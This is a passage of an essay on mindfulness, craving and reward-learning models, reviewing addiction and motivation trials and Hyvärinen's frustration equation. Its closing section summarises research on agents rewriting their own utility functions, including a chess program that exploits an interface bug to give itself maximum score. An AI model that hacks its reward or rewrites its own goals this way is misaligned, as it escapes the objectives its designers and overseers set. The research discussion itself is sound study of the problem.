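Many more trials have measured craving but not value. *Mindfulness interventions for craving reduction in substance use disorders and behavioral addictions* (Demina, Petit and colleagues, 2023) pooled 17 randomized trials with 1,228 participants. After mindfulness training, craving was 0.70 standard deviations lower than in the comparison groups, a medium to large effect. But the results varied so much between trials that Demina and colleagues declined to conclude that the effect is that large, and they rated the quality of the evidence as low. Earlier meta-analyses estimated effects from 0.13 to 0.90, and one found no clear difference. The trials behind the 0.13 estimate had the most consistent results.

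*Mindfulness training for smoking cessation* (Brewer, Mallik and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known result for tobacco. The study compared mindfulness training with the American Lung Association's standard programme. Seventeen weeks after the study began, 31% of the mindfulness group and 6% of the other group were not smoking.

The most informative recent trial is probably the one reported in *Mindfulness Training vs Recovery Support for Opioid Use, Craving, and Anxiety* (Schuman-Olivier, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 196 adults taking buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, to 24 weeks of mindfulness groups or support groups that used other established techniques. Both met online for the same amount of time. Craving fell by 67% with mindfulness and by 44% with support, a difference of half a standard deviation. But participants in both groups used illicit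 opioids in about 13% of the two-week periods checked. Craving was a secondary outcome, and only 59% of participants completed the trial.

Results for other drugs and habits are mixed:

- *Immediate Effects of Mindful Awareness in Body-oriented Therapy* found no difference in opioid craving between people who received the therapy along with medication and people who received medication alone. Their average craving was low to begin with, at 1.6 on an 11-point scale.
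- In a 2026 trial, *Added value of mindfulness in a digital cannabis intervention*, frequent users cut down for longer with an online programme that combined mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy than with the therapy alone. Many participants dropped out.
- For digital mindfulness programmes aimed at weight and eating, *Effects of mindfulness-based digital health interventions on BMI and weight-related behaviours* (2026) estimates a reduction in emotional eating of 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations. Whether this is statistically significant depends on an assumption in the analysis.

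Mindfulness training probably reduces craving for some people, though by how much is uncertain. But these trials also pose a problem for the relearning explanation. According to Demina and colleagues, participants in most of the trials they pooled were probably abstinent, and nobody asked the patients in the buprenorphine trial to take opioids attentively. If participants weren't using the drug, they couldn't learn from new experience that it was worse than they remembered.

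Brewer could reply that people can learn from memory. The smoking app asks users to recall their last cigarette in detail before they decide whether to smoke another. But users may overvalue the cigarette they remember, which is the same error that attention is supposed to correct.

### Learning to enjoy other things

Eric Garland's programme, Mindfulness-Oriented Recovery Enhancement, teaches people to notice craving, reinterpret upsetting events and savour ordinary pleasures. They practise savouring by concentrating on the pleasant features of a natural reward and then on the good feelings it produces.

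*Positive Emotion Dysregulation in Opioid Use Disorder* (Garland, Hudak and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 160 people who took opioids for chronic pain. Participants looked at pleasant pictures and tried to enjoy them more while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One electrical response grew during this effort in people who were not addicted, but not in those who were.

Some of the participants then took either Garland's eight-week programme or supportive group therapy. Among the 62 with recordings from before and after treatment, the response to savouring became stronger in Garland's programme than in the therapy group. Craving was also about 11 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100, although the difference could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to 21. People with a stronger response after treatment reported less craving three months later. Opioid use has also fallen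 in some trials of the programme. *The Impact of Nonpharmacological Interventions on Opioid Use for Chronic Noncancer Pain* summarizes one with current and former military personnel, in which opioid use fell by 20.7%, compared with 3.9% in supportive therapy.

Garland (2026), in *Positive Emotion Regulation in Addiction*, argues that drugs become relatively less attractive when people respond more to natural rewards. This is a form of the replacement explanation, with sunsets and meals replacing the drug instead of meditative bliss. But it could equally be relearning in which the value of natural rewards rises, rather than the drug's value falling. Suppose someone's brain values an evening walk at 2, and the walk turns out to be worth 8 when she pays attention to it. With a learning rate of 0.3, the brain's estimate rises to 3.8 after one walk. Since choices depend on the gap between two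 values, this would help her stay off the drug even if the drug's value never changed. Replacement and relearning would then describe the same process.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from savouring, because Garland's programme combines three kinds of training and the trials test them together. Garland cites a meta-analysis of other programmes that cultivate positive emotions, including through savouring and gratitude. Their pooled effect on substance use was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

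### Other reasons craving might fall

Extinction is the gradual loss of a learned response when a cue keeps appearing without the reward that used to follow it. Some of the treatments described in *Are virtual reality (VR) interventions for substance use disorders designed for implementation?* deliberately use extinction by repeatedly showing people drug cues. Extinction fits the abstinent patients better than relearning does, because they met reminders of the drug and did not take it. The same formula covers extinction with r set to 0, so a value of 10 would fall to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4. In Brewer's smoking app, people who rode out a craving were in effect practising extinction, while people who smoked attentively were doing what should help under the relearning account. Randomly assigning smokers to one practice or the other would show which matters more.

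Craving may also need mental images to persist. Someone who wants a cigarette pictures lighting it and imagines the first drag, and these images take up working memory, the limited store for what a person is currently thinking about. Watching one's breath or bodily sensations uses some of the same capacity. Demina and colleagues cite a review of laboratory experiments which concluded that mindfulness generally reduces craving by occupying working memory and by suppressing responses to the craving. If occupying working memory reduces craving, relief should come quickly and might not outlast the exercise, and the stored value need not change. This explanation fits the eating app less well, because users begin its exercise by imagining the food they crave.

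Ordinary distraction might work too. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their smoking study may have used methods other than mindfulness, and they recommend comparing the exercise with distraction and suppression.

Another possibility is that people become better at not acting on their cravings. *Mindfulness-based treatment of addiction* describes mindfulness as exercise for the brain networks that control attention and impulses. *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation* (Elwafi, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2013) reports a result that this would explain. The correlation between how strongly people craved cigarettes and how much they smoked fell from 0.58 before training to 0.13 by the end of treatment. If people had simply come to value smoking less, we would expect craving and smoking to fall together. The correlation could also have shrunk because fewer people were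 smoking, which would leave less variation in how much people smoked.

Expectation is particularly hard to rule out in the app studies. The apps teach people how habits form and how paying attention can weaken them, and then have them rate how content they feel after indulging. Someone who has just been taught that a cigarette should be disappointing may well report disappointment. Expectation explains less of the difference in the buprenorphine trial, because the comparison group also received a plausible treatment of the same length.

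Finally, *The Mechanisms of Mindfulness in the Treatment of Mental Illness and Addiction* mentions a proposal that peaceful or blissful states can substitute for a drug high, making meditation a "positive addiction" that people should eventually give up as well. This is the replacement explanation again. It may apply to some patients, but beginners on a short course presumably don't often experience anything that could substitute for heroin.

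### From one habit to craving in general

If the relearning explanation is right, reward learning itself weakened the craving, which supports the training reading. Extinction would support that reading too, but distraction would not. Relearning would also explain why giving up a craving need not take the enormous energy that Schultz expects, because the person is using the built-in mechanism instead of working against it.

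The aim reading gains much less support, because the value of a cigarette would fall whether or not the smoker was trying to obtain reward. The training might even make the aim reading truer of people than before. Brewer's smoking programme encourages smokers to ask whether they really like what they are doing, and someone who asked this about everything and acted on the answer would be deliberately choosing by reward.

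The Buddhist claim is much broader than anything these studies tested, because it covers craving for everything, including things that are thoroughly enjoyable. The learning rule lowers a value only when the experience is worse than predicted. Ludwig and colleagues quote the diary of a participant in a mindful-eating programme who ate a caramel brownie and ice cream with full attention and found it "amazing". If it was better than she expected, its value should have gone up. Relearning of this kind would leave people wanting good things as much as ever, or more, so it can't explain how someone like Weber could enjoy his pleasures more keenly and long for them less.

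Brewer cites a discourse in which the Buddha tells a householder named Tapussa about his own early reluctance to give up sensual pleasure. He overcame it by seeing the drawbacks of such pleasure, which fits relearning, and by coming to know the rewards of renouncing it, which fits replacement. But the drawbacks the Buddha lists for Mahānāma, such as mosquitoes, thieves and hateful heirs, are troubles that come with earning and keeping wealth over a lifetime, and people wouldn't discover them by carefully tasting a food they crave.

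The account becomes more general if people attend to the craving itself. *Can Mindfulness Address Maladaptive Eating Behaviors?* suggests that craving may be a core link in reward-based learning, and in the smoking app's exercise for riding out an urge, people observe what the urge feels like. Craving often feels tense and restless, even when its object is delicious. If the brain learns that grasping feels bad, it should value grasping less, whatever the object, even if the brownie seems as good as ever. This would resemble the way meditators may learn to let go in order to enter jhāna, and it is much closer to what the Buddhist texts describe. But the app studies estimated the value of eating and smoking, not the value of grasping, so they provide no direct evidence for this broader account.

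Researchers could test this by training smokers to pay attention only to cigarettes and then measuring their craving for sweets, praise or their phones. Those other cravings should stay the same if the brain has learned only that cigarettes are disappointing, but weaken if it has learned something about craving in general. The existing hints conflict. A general mindfulness course changed people's brain responses to fruit juice, but Chapin learned to enter jhāna at will and noticed no change in other desires.

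## Do people still act when craving weakens?

People who stop craving things might also stop acting. Rats that lose the dopamine in their striatum no longer feed themselves, even though they still seem to enjoy sugar. If people who weakened their craving became similarly inactive, this would support the reward-maximizer model, because they would be acting less when reward motivated them less. If they kept working, eating and looking after their children, either something other than reward would be motivating them, or craving would be only part of how people seek reward.

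### Less motivated but no worse at the task

Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018), in *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, tested the effects of a single short meditation session. In most of their experiments, some people listened to recorded instructions to focus on their breathing, and others listened to instructions to think about whatever came to mind. Both groups then learned what task was coming, rated their motivation to do it, and said how many minutes they were willing to spend on it.

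| Participants | Task | Motivation after meditating | Performance (meditation group first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 109 adults in the US | Difficult anagrams | 0.46 standard deviations lower | Not measured |
| 148 working adults in France | Editing two cover letters | 0.34 lower | Quality 4.6 against 4.4 out of 7 |
| 199 adults in the US | Anagrams for five minutes | 0.39 lower | 3.1 against 2.4 solved |
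| 90 adults in the US | Copying legal text for two minutes | 0.47 lower | 59 against 56 words typed |
| 99 adults in the US | Thinking of uses for a brick for two minutes | Not measured | 5.9 against 6.3 uses |

The only statistically reliable difference was that the meditators solved more anagrams. In that experiment, they attended to sensations throughout the body, while the other participants read the news or wrote about their past month. Meditation still lowered motivation when people were told that others had enjoyed editing the letters, and when they had the chance of a $10 bonus for copying text well. Hafenbrack and Vohs also pooled their results, including those from unpublished experiments. Meditation lowered motivation by 0.28 standard deviations across six experiments with 745 people, but made no detectable difference to performance across 14 experiments with 1,588 people.

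Their explanation is that meditation has two effects that cancel out. People think less about the future and feel less alert and active, so they are less eager to start. But they also put their worries aside and concentrate better once they have started. The evidence is fairly weak. People reported how alert they had felt only after doing the task, which could have affected their memory. The brick experiment, which tested the effect on worries, did not measure motivation, so nobody has shown the two effects cancelling in the same people.

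Performance might also have held up simply because three of the four performance tasks lasted only two or five minutes and ended when time ran out. Someone who would rather have stopped had little opportunity to. Hafenbrack and Vohs point out that employees often choose what to work on, and that unmotivated ones may put tasks off. We would learn more about whether people still act from an experiment in which they could quit whenever they liked.

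These experiments show that people can feel less like doing something and still do it equally well. They don't test how people act without craving, because fifteen minutes of breathing doesn't remove anyone's craving and few people crave anagrams. The meditators in Kirk's money game may be another example, since their brains reacted less to the prospect of winning but they played just as well.

A later experiment suggests that the kind of task matters. In *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*, Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022) criticized Hafenbrack and Vohs for lumping different kinds of motivation together, not measuring motivation beforehand, and using tasks that meant little to the participants. Oberleiter's team asked 91 people to name something they wanted to achieve in the next seven days. About half then followed a ten-minute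 guided meditation from the Headspace app, and the rest watched a video about the history of emojis.

Meditation shifted people's motivation towards doing things because they enjoyed or valued them, by about 0.48 standard deviations. Motivation by outside rewards and punishments barely changed. The shift was much larger, at 1.13 standard deviations, in people who started out well below average in mindfulness. The study used different tasks and measures from the earlier work, so it was not a replication. It was also small, lost 56 of the 147 people it had randomly assigned, and did not measure whether participants achieved their goals.

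Two other experiments found higher motivation after mindfulness. In *Mindfulness Enhances Episodic Memory Performance*, people reported more intrinsic motivation, the kind that comes from interest and enjoyment, after a mindfulness exercise than after a distracting task. They also reported more than people who had done neither, but that difference could have been due to chance. In *A multicenter feasibility study on implementing a brief mindful breathing exercise*, university students felt more motivated for a class when it began with the exercise than when it began as usual, though they may have expected it to help.

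Perhaps meditation makes people less eager to do a stranger's word puzzles and more eager to do what they care about. That would fit the Buddhist distinction between craving and chanda, the wholesome wish to act. To test this, researchers would need to give the same people both kinds of task.

### Pain that bothers people less

Craving includes the urge to make unpleasant things stop, so pain offers a parallel test. If meditation weakens that urge without dulling the senses, pain should feel as strong as before but bother people less, as in the Buddha's simile of the two arrows.

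Experienced meditators report something like this. In 2013, Antoine Lutz and colleagues applied painful heat to expert meditators and novices. The experts rated the heat as intense as the novices did, but less unpleasant. David Perlman and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2010 when long-term meditators openly observed whatever they were experiencing, but not when they concentrated on a single object. The pattern is less clear in beginners. *Mindfulness and Emotion Regulation* (Guendelman, Medeiros and Rampes, 2017) cites reviews in which patients with chronic pain reported that the pain itself became less intense after a mindfulness course.

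The expert results don't quite match the Buddhist account either. In the sequence from contact to craving, unpleasantness belongs to feeling tone, which a trained disciple still has. On a strict reading, the heat should have stayed just as unpleasant, and only the experts' reaction to it should have changed. A defender of the account could reply that when people rate unpleasantness, they also count how much they want the pain to stop. The experts had also spent years in a tradition that teaches them to separate a sensation from their reaction to it, which may have affected how they used the two scales.

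Neither rating measures what people would do. Experimenters could give meditators a button that ends the heat and see how long they wait before pressing it. Someone with no urge to escape should still press it if the heat might burn them. Gary Weber says he pulls his hand out of a fire, but this may be only a reflex.

### Busy lives without a sense of deciding

Martin interviewed people who reported much larger changes, and arranged their reports along a continuum of what he calls locations. At Location 4, the furthest of the four common ones, people typically reported no emotions, no thoughts about themselves and no sense of making decisions. They felt that everything, including their own actions, simply happened.

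They were still active, though. One was a doctoral student at a major university, another a young professor with a promising career, and a third an executive who advised organizations and served on boards. Participants at all locations generally kept their hobbies, their politics and their tastes in food and clothes. Many had worried about how to explain the change to their colleagues, but then got through a whole day at work without anyone noticing.

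This is good evidence that people can lead demanding lives without feeling that they are deciding anything. It is weaker evidence about craving, because Martin's questions covered the sense of self, thinking, emotion, perception and memory, but not motivation. He came closest to asking about motivation on a warm day, when he asked a heterosexual man at Location 4 about the women sunbathing around the campus in swimsuits. The man said that his eyes occasionally turned towards one of them but that nothing further arose. In Buddhist terms, he seems to be describing contact that does not lead to craving.

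But Martin also found a reason to doubt such reports. A retired doctor at Location 2 lost his father and sister within a week, while one of his children was going through serious difficulties. Over dinner he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful. Meanwhile, his girlfriend told Martin's colleague that he was sleeping badly, had little appetite, was unusually tense and had less interest in sex. Martin saw the same mismatch in the two other participants he followed up during very stressful periods.

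If people can overlook stress that is obvious to a partner, they can presumably overlook craving too. Their behaviour might then stay the same because they still have the craving but no longer notice it. Martin also required participants to belong to a community that accepted their claims, which adds to the doubt. Slate Star Codex (2019) notes that Martin practises Reiki, a form of spiritual healing, and is not "the most sober of skeptics", but still considers the project interesting. Reports from colleagues and family, gathered before and after the change, would be more convincing than the participants' impression that nobody had noticed.

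Habit may partly explain how these people kept going. Many of those further along the continuum remembered to collect a child from school every day but forgot one-off appointments with the doctor. If Martin's participants were acting on values they had learned earlier, like the cleaning robot, the training reading could be true of them even if they no longer felt drawn to anything. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because a doctorate involves many new problems, and the people who forgot appointments planned around it by putting up reminder lists on doors and televisions.

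### Is craving an extra layer?

Kaj Sotala's model in *From self to craving (three characteristics series)* would explain why people still act when craving weakens. In this model, many processes in the brain pursue goals without any craving. For instance, a person can work out how to get a truck on top of a column of blocks without needing to think about themselves. Craving is a fast extra layer on top of these processes that pushes the person to prolong whatever feels especially good and get away from whatever feels especially bad. Sotala thinks craving tends to be so loud that people have trouble noticing their other motives.

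A visit to the dentist shows how the layers can conflict. Without craving, someone with a toothache can weigh the unpleasantness of the visit against months of pain and make an appointment. With craving, even the thought of the drill is unpleasant, so the person gets immediate relief by thinking about something else, but the tooth gets worse and hurts more later. Sotala compares this to wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. On this view, a person who lost craving would get better at some things.

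Sotala once spent a few hours in a state that seemed free of craving, and tested it with the coldest shower available. The water had the usual physical effects, including gasping and a racing heart. It also felt bad, but the feeling didn't compel any action. Sotala then thought that staying too long might be unhealthy, and stepped out. Sotala acknowledges that this is one person's memory of an unusual state, but it describes the pattern that the pain experiments don't test, in which someone feels the unpleasantness in full and acts for a different reason. A reader who defends the model gives the gentler example of a person relaxing on a beach who reaches for a mango smoothie.

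Another reader objected that craving may just be ordinary motivation at high strength. We can weigh our aversion to the dentist against our desire for healthy teeth, which suggests that the two are the same kind of thing. On this view, we call either one craving when it is strong enough to stop us from thinking straight. Sotala concedes that this is possible. Craving and ordinary motivation feel different in kind, but that isn't strong evidence about how the brain produces them, and a large enough difference in degree can feel like a difference in kind.

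Suppose a woman's wish for healthy teeth counts 3 in favour of going to the dentist and her dread of the drill counts 5 against, so she stays at home. If meditation halved all her motives, the figures would be 1.5 and 2.5, and she would still stay at home. If it removed only the dread, she would go. So if meditators start keeping appointments they used to avoid, meditation can't be weakening all their motives equally.

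However, such a result wouldn't prove that there are two layers, because meditation might weaken whichever motives are strongest, and the dread was the stronger one. A better test would use a motive that is very strong but calm, such as a parent's determination to get a sick child to hospital. If craving is only a matter of how strong a motive is, practice that weakens craving should weaken this determination too, but if craving is a separate layer, the determination should survive.

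If craving is motivation at high strength, a person who loses it could still be seeking reward, only less frantically. If Sotala is right, such a person acts from goals for which pleasant and unpleasant feelings are mainly signals of success or failure. The pleasure reading of the reward-maximizer model would then be false of them, and probably the aim reading too. The training reading could still be true, since reward may have shaped those goals. Sotala admits that he has no complete theory of the lower layer's goals.

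A third reader noted that people can want things without enjoying them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that craving is directed only at feelings. Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction has the same implication. Sotala's upper layer may therefore combine two processes, avoidance of bad feelings and attraction to cues, and meditation might weaken one more than the other.

### Calm, depression and apathy

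Giving up desire can sound like depression, one symptom of which is a marked loss of interest in nearly all activities. Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist, takes up this objection in *Recapitulating and unifying interventions*. He imagines programming an agent to believe that everything is completely uncertain and beyond its control. The agent would expect almost no reward from anything it did, so it would want almost nothing and would stop pursuing goals.

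Hyvärinen argues that this agent would not be depressed. A depressed person also judges their life against some standard, perhaps by comparing themselves with others. Suppose someone thinks they should get 10 units of reward a week but gets 3. They suffer from the shortfall and conclude that something is wrong with them. Buddhist training is supposed to lower the standard along with the expectations, and if the standard falls to 3, getting 3 no longer causes this suffering.

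This plausibly explains why wanting little need not be miserable, but not why someone who wants little would still act. Hyvärinen's agent suffers less than a depressed person but does just as little. That looks a lot like apathy, a loss of motivation that need not involve distress. The executive who sits on boards must therefore differ from this agent in some further way.

Hyvärinen replies that even most meditation masters can't eliminate all their desires, and that most people in industrialized societies would benefit from having fewer. Full-time monks and nuns may come closer, but their way of life is designed for people who want very little. He also suggests how action could continue without craving or aversion. When we walk, we constantly avoid falling over without fearing it, because the brain has learned to keep us balanced. Much of what a contented person does might work the same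 way, though this is less persuasive for tasks like writing a dissertation.

There is some evidence that mindful people are not generally apathetic. Guendelman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which more mindful people tended to be more conscientious. But these were correlations, and mindfulness in daily life is not the same as years of meditation practice.

Meditation does seem to cause a harmful loss of motivation in some people, though, as some of the Western Buddhists in *The varieties of contemplative experience* reported. Willoughby Britton, a psychologist who has studied such cases, heard from a parent who still got their two young children ready for bed and kissed them goodnight but felt nothing for them. "It was like I was dead," the parent said. An observer might have noticed no change, so unchanged behaviour is poor evidence that someone is well. Some of Martin's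 busy professionals could have been in a similar condition, although almost all his participants said they would not want to go back.

Interviews like these don't measure how common the problem is. Nor do they establish that losing craving caused it, since people may also have lost chanda or become depressed for other reasons. Sotala thinks some loss of motivation is temporary. People who have always driven themselves with guilt or anxiety may have nothing to replace it with at first. Sotala describes a man who, after what he took to be the first stage of awakening, wondered how he would decide what to do again. He sat still until he was tired, then went to bed. He seems to have done very little for several years before he found new motives and became busy again.

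A loss of motivation can also reflect good judgement. Oberleiter and colleagues mention the argument that mindful people notice more clearly when a job conflicts with their values, and so put less effort into it. Some of Martin's participants got divorced when their marriages kept disturbing their peace, which could have been wisdom or avoidance, depending on the marriage. Sotala worries that a person with little craving may also feel little need to improve, and may respond to their own depression, or to the harm their anger does to someone else, with "why not".

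## Would a reward maximizer ever weaken its own reward-seeking?

Some people apparently lose much of their craving and go on working, eating and looking after their families. It is less clear why an agent that wants as much reward as possible would choose such a change. Hyvärinen (2022), in *Painful intelligence*, uses the theory of reward-seeking agents to explain human suffering, and derives from it much the same remedies that Buddhists and Stoics recommend. His theory lets us work out what an agent would gain and lose by wanting less. (He has meditated for several decades, according to HIIT's *Human AI learns to emulate pain*, so he knew the remedies before he had the theory.)

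### Why more reward doesn't help for long

Hyvärinen proposes that people suffer mainly from reward loss, the amount by which a reward falls short of what they expected. Unlike the prediction error δ, reward loss is never negative. It is zero when a reward beats expectations, so pleasant surprises don't cancel unpleasant ones.

Collecting more reward is a poor remedy for frustration because expectations rise with it. Suppose the cleaning robot usually earns 10 per room, then spends a month in a very dusty building where it earns 30. It learns to expect 30. When it returns to its usual rooms, it still earns 10 in each, but that is now 20 less than it expects. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* concludes that a reward maximizer is insatiable. A merciful programmer could let the robot stop after a certain amount, but evolution doesn't seem to have given humans a stopping point. People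 also can't simply decide to find something else rewarding.

Maximization alone doesn't make an agent insatiable. If an agent's reward is capped at 1 per step and it gets 1 at every step, it has nothing more to seek and no shortfall to suffer from. Hyvärinen's argument also depends on rewards having no practical ceiling, which is truer of money and status than of water.

### The frustration equation

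How much a disappointment hurts also depends on what the agent does with it. *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, a chapter of Hyvärinen's book, gives this equation:

frustration = perceived shortfall × certainty × attention × (simulations + 1)

Certainty, from 0 to 1, is how sure the agent is that it fell short. Attention includes how seriously the agent takes the loss. Simulations are the times it relives the event or imagines it in advance, and the 1 stands for the event itself. Hyvärinen multiplies the terms because he thinks there is no frustration if any of them is zero.

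Suppose a man expects 8 units of reward from a party and gets 3. He is certain about this, gives it his full attention, and replays the evening three times on the way home. The table shows what happens if he changes one thing at a time, and then all of them at once.

| | Shortfall | Certainty | Attention | Simulations + 1 | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
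| Half the attention | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Expects 5 instead of 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| No replays | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| All three changes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

He saves 15 of the 19 units by giving up only the replays, and he can go on wanting parties as much as before. The equation can therefore much more easily explain how meditation could reduce suffering than why it would reduce craving.

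Hyvärinen has separate explanations for reduced craving. If a person expects less from something, they have less reason to want it. In *Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering*, he divides an expected reward into its size and probability. A lottery for a Porsche becomes less tempting if the odds get worse or the Porsche turns out to be second-hand. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised people going to the public baths to picture the splashing, shoving, abuse and theft they were likely to meet there.

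Such reflections often have little effect, because the brain learns most of its expectations from experience rather than arguments. *Retraining neural networks by meditation* suggests that meditators overcome this by repeatedly watching pleasures end, which gives the brain direct evidence that they don't last. Concentrating on the breath also leaves less room for replays. With practice, people may learn to notice a desire as it forms and stop before planning how to satisfy it.

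The attention term is harder to reconcile with what meditators do. Mindfulness courses teach people to attend closely to unpleasant experiences, which should make them worse according to the equation. Hyvärinen answers that experienced meditators attend to their own awareness of the loss, and so pay less attention to the loss. This may be right, but it makes attention difficult to measure independently of how much someone is suffering.

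### Does the training pay for itself?

Suppose the man loses 100 units of reward to the training, through lost evenings and sore knees, and each later disappointment produces 1 unit of frustration instead of 20. If frustration counts as negative reward, he avoids losing 19 units each time. After six disappointments he has avoided losing 114 units, more than he lost to the training. A reward maximizer that expected at least six such disappointments would choose the training.

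An impatient reward maximizer might not weaken its own reward-seeking. If the disappointments come one step apart, starting one step after the training, and the discount factor is 0.9, the training produces a net gain only at the ninth disappointment. With a discount factor of 0.8 it never does, because all the future savings together are worth only 76 units today.

If frustration does not count as negative reward, the party brings the man 3 units whether or not he has trained, so the 100 he spends on training gains him nothing. He should then train only if it raises his reward in some other way.

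Whether frustration counts toward an agent's return depends on how the agent is built. In the usual theory it doesn't, and is instead an error that the agent learns from. But a designer can add something like it to the reward. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a program whose reward function combines ordinary reward with expectations and comparisons, then subtracts a term for pain. In humans, the answer depends partly on how the brain works. People will turn down good opportunities to avoid disappointment, which suggests that it works as a punishment.

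Relief from suffering might not increase reward. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) argues that suffering involves a loss of control and a sense that one cannot escape, as well as negative feeling. Training could weaken that sense of being trapped without changing the negative reward.

Counting frustration as negative reward can also make a free gamble worth less than nothing. Suppose the gamble pays 10 or nothing on the toss of a fair coin. An agent that knows the odds expects 5, so it falls short by 5 half the time. Its frustration averages 2.5 per toss, and the gamble is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If the agent mentally replays each loss three times and feels the same frustration each time, its frustration averages 10 and the gamble is worth 5 − 10 = −5. A reward maximizer that ruminates this way would do better to lose interest in such gambles, and better still to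 stop ruminating and keep playing.

### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a different account of what such an agent might gain. They identify pleasure with reward but define happiness as the prediction error δ, so happiness depends on how things turn out compared with expectations. In one of their examples, a plane passenger is enjoying a free drink when she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but the news is much worse than she expected, so overall she is unhappy. If she had been sure from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement would hardly have changed her expectations, and she would at least have been happy about the drink.

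An agent that predicts its world accurately has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. In the coin gamble, its errors are +5 and −5. Daswani and Leike think this may explain why people often return to roughly their old level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. Lower expectations can therefore make an agent happy only while they are wrong. If the man at the party expects 1 unit and keeps getting 3, he will learn to expect 3. This definition makes it hard to explain lasting contentment like Weber's, which Hyvärinen can attribute to less attention and fewer replays.

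An agent could avoid the problem by not learning. If it always expects the future to be worse than the worst possible outcome, everything is a pleasant surprise. But Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would not do anything sensible. In their small example, an agent can stay where it is and get nothing, or lose 1 unit of reward by moving to a place that gives it 2 units at every later step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves and gets neither reward nor happiness, while a slightly optimistic one moves, is unhappy for one step, and is then happy until its predictions match the rewards.

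They add that an agent that tries to maximize its own happiness "is no longer a reinforcement learner". By that standard, someone who meditates to be less disappointed is maximizing something other than reward.

Their definition has only modest support from data on people. They applied it to a smartphone experiment in which more than 18,000 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and rated their happiness every few rounds. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings. A model in which happiness follows accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive.

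### What else could repay the effort?

If frustration doesn't count as negative reward, a defender of the reward-maximizer model has to find some other benefit that makes the training worthwhile, and there are several candidates.

- **Bliss.** Jhāna would repay a great deal of effort if it is as pleasant as people say, although some who can enter it at will seldom bother. Many people also enjoy ordinary meditation. Hyvärinen considers it unresolved why an empty mind tends to be happy. If the reason is only that it isn't simulating losses, this is relief from frustration again and not a separate reward.
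- **Better decisions.** A person with fewer cravings might eat better, keep dental appointments and spend less effort on things they can't have. They might also learn less from their mistakes. In *Epilogue*, Hyvärinen imagines a drug that abolishes all error signals and, as a side effect, prevents people from learning that new things are rewarding. The experienced meditators who learned less from negative feedback may have paid a small part of that price.
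- **Social approval.** Families, teachers and fellow meditators may admire someone who practises seriously. Approval can arrive in the first week, so it could keep a beginner going long before craving weakens. But it rewards people for seeming free of craving as well as for being free of it.
- **Satisfaction from helping others.** Hyvärinen notes that altruistic action seems to bring evolved rewards of its own. A person who pursued these in place of status might want less for themselves and still be seeking reward.
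- **Hope of a good rebirth.** Agents act on the reward they predict, so a heavenly realm can motivate someone whether or not it exists. Suppose a monk thinks he has a one in ten chance of a rebirth worth a million units, fifty years from now. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, that prospect is worth about 515 units today, easily enough to justify a cost of 100.

The last calculation would justify almost any practice, including one that didn't work. Hope is also a better explanation on the aim reading than on the training reading, since a reward after death can't reinforce anything during life. The promise would have to appeal to the monk through pleasures he already knows, as it did for Nanda, who practised to win the nymphs.

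I think better decisions are the most promising of these candidates, because they would give a reward maximizer a reason to weaken craving itself, whereas bliss, approval and hope only give it a reason to do whatever brings them.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Hyvärinen's insatiable agent always gains from more reward. In homeostatic models, reward is instead the reduction of a need. The body has a target for its temperature, blood sugar and so on, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to the target:

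reward = distance from target before − distance from target after

If a hungry man is 10 units from his target and a meal takes him to 4, his reward is 6. A second helping that takes him to 0 gives him 4. A third would leave him 6 units too full, for a reward of −6, so he stops eating without needing a separate stopping rule.

Such an agent also has no reason to create a need just to enjoy relieving it. Going from 0 to 10 units of hunger gives it a reward of −10, and eating until the hunger is gone gives it +10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is −10 + 9 = −1.

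A homeostatic agent matches Weber much better than the insatiable robot does. Once its needs are met, it doesn't long for more either. It might then seem to have given up seeking reward, but it would start again as soon as it got cold.

The model explains ordinary craving less well. People with full stomachs still want dessert, and rich people still want money. An undated talk abstract from the University of Virginia describes the brain as rewarding each positive surprise with a pulse of dopamine, which people experience as a pulse of satisfaction. In this account, people get fewer pulses now that food and comfort arrive without surprise, so they grow restless and look for stronger ones. The Yoga Nidra study is a reason to doubt that dopamine feels like satisfaction, but this kind of restlessness would explain why meeting people's needs doesn't end their craving.

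A person can narrow the gap between what he has and his target by getting more or by lowering the target. A man who has less status than he wants could work for a promotion, or he could come to want less status. Lowering the target takes less effort, but it changes the standard by which he judges his life. Whether a reward maximizer would do this depends on whether it judges the change by the old standard or the new one.

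### Would an agent rewrite its own goals?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem mathematically. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function (the rule for scoring outcomes) that it will have at the next step. In the paper's example, a chess program that gets a reward for winning discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 whatever happens.

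Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The name does not refer to pleasant feelings. A *realistic* agent judges the future by its current utility function, and foresees that its later self will act on whatever function it has then. An *ignorant* agent also uses its current function, but assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now.

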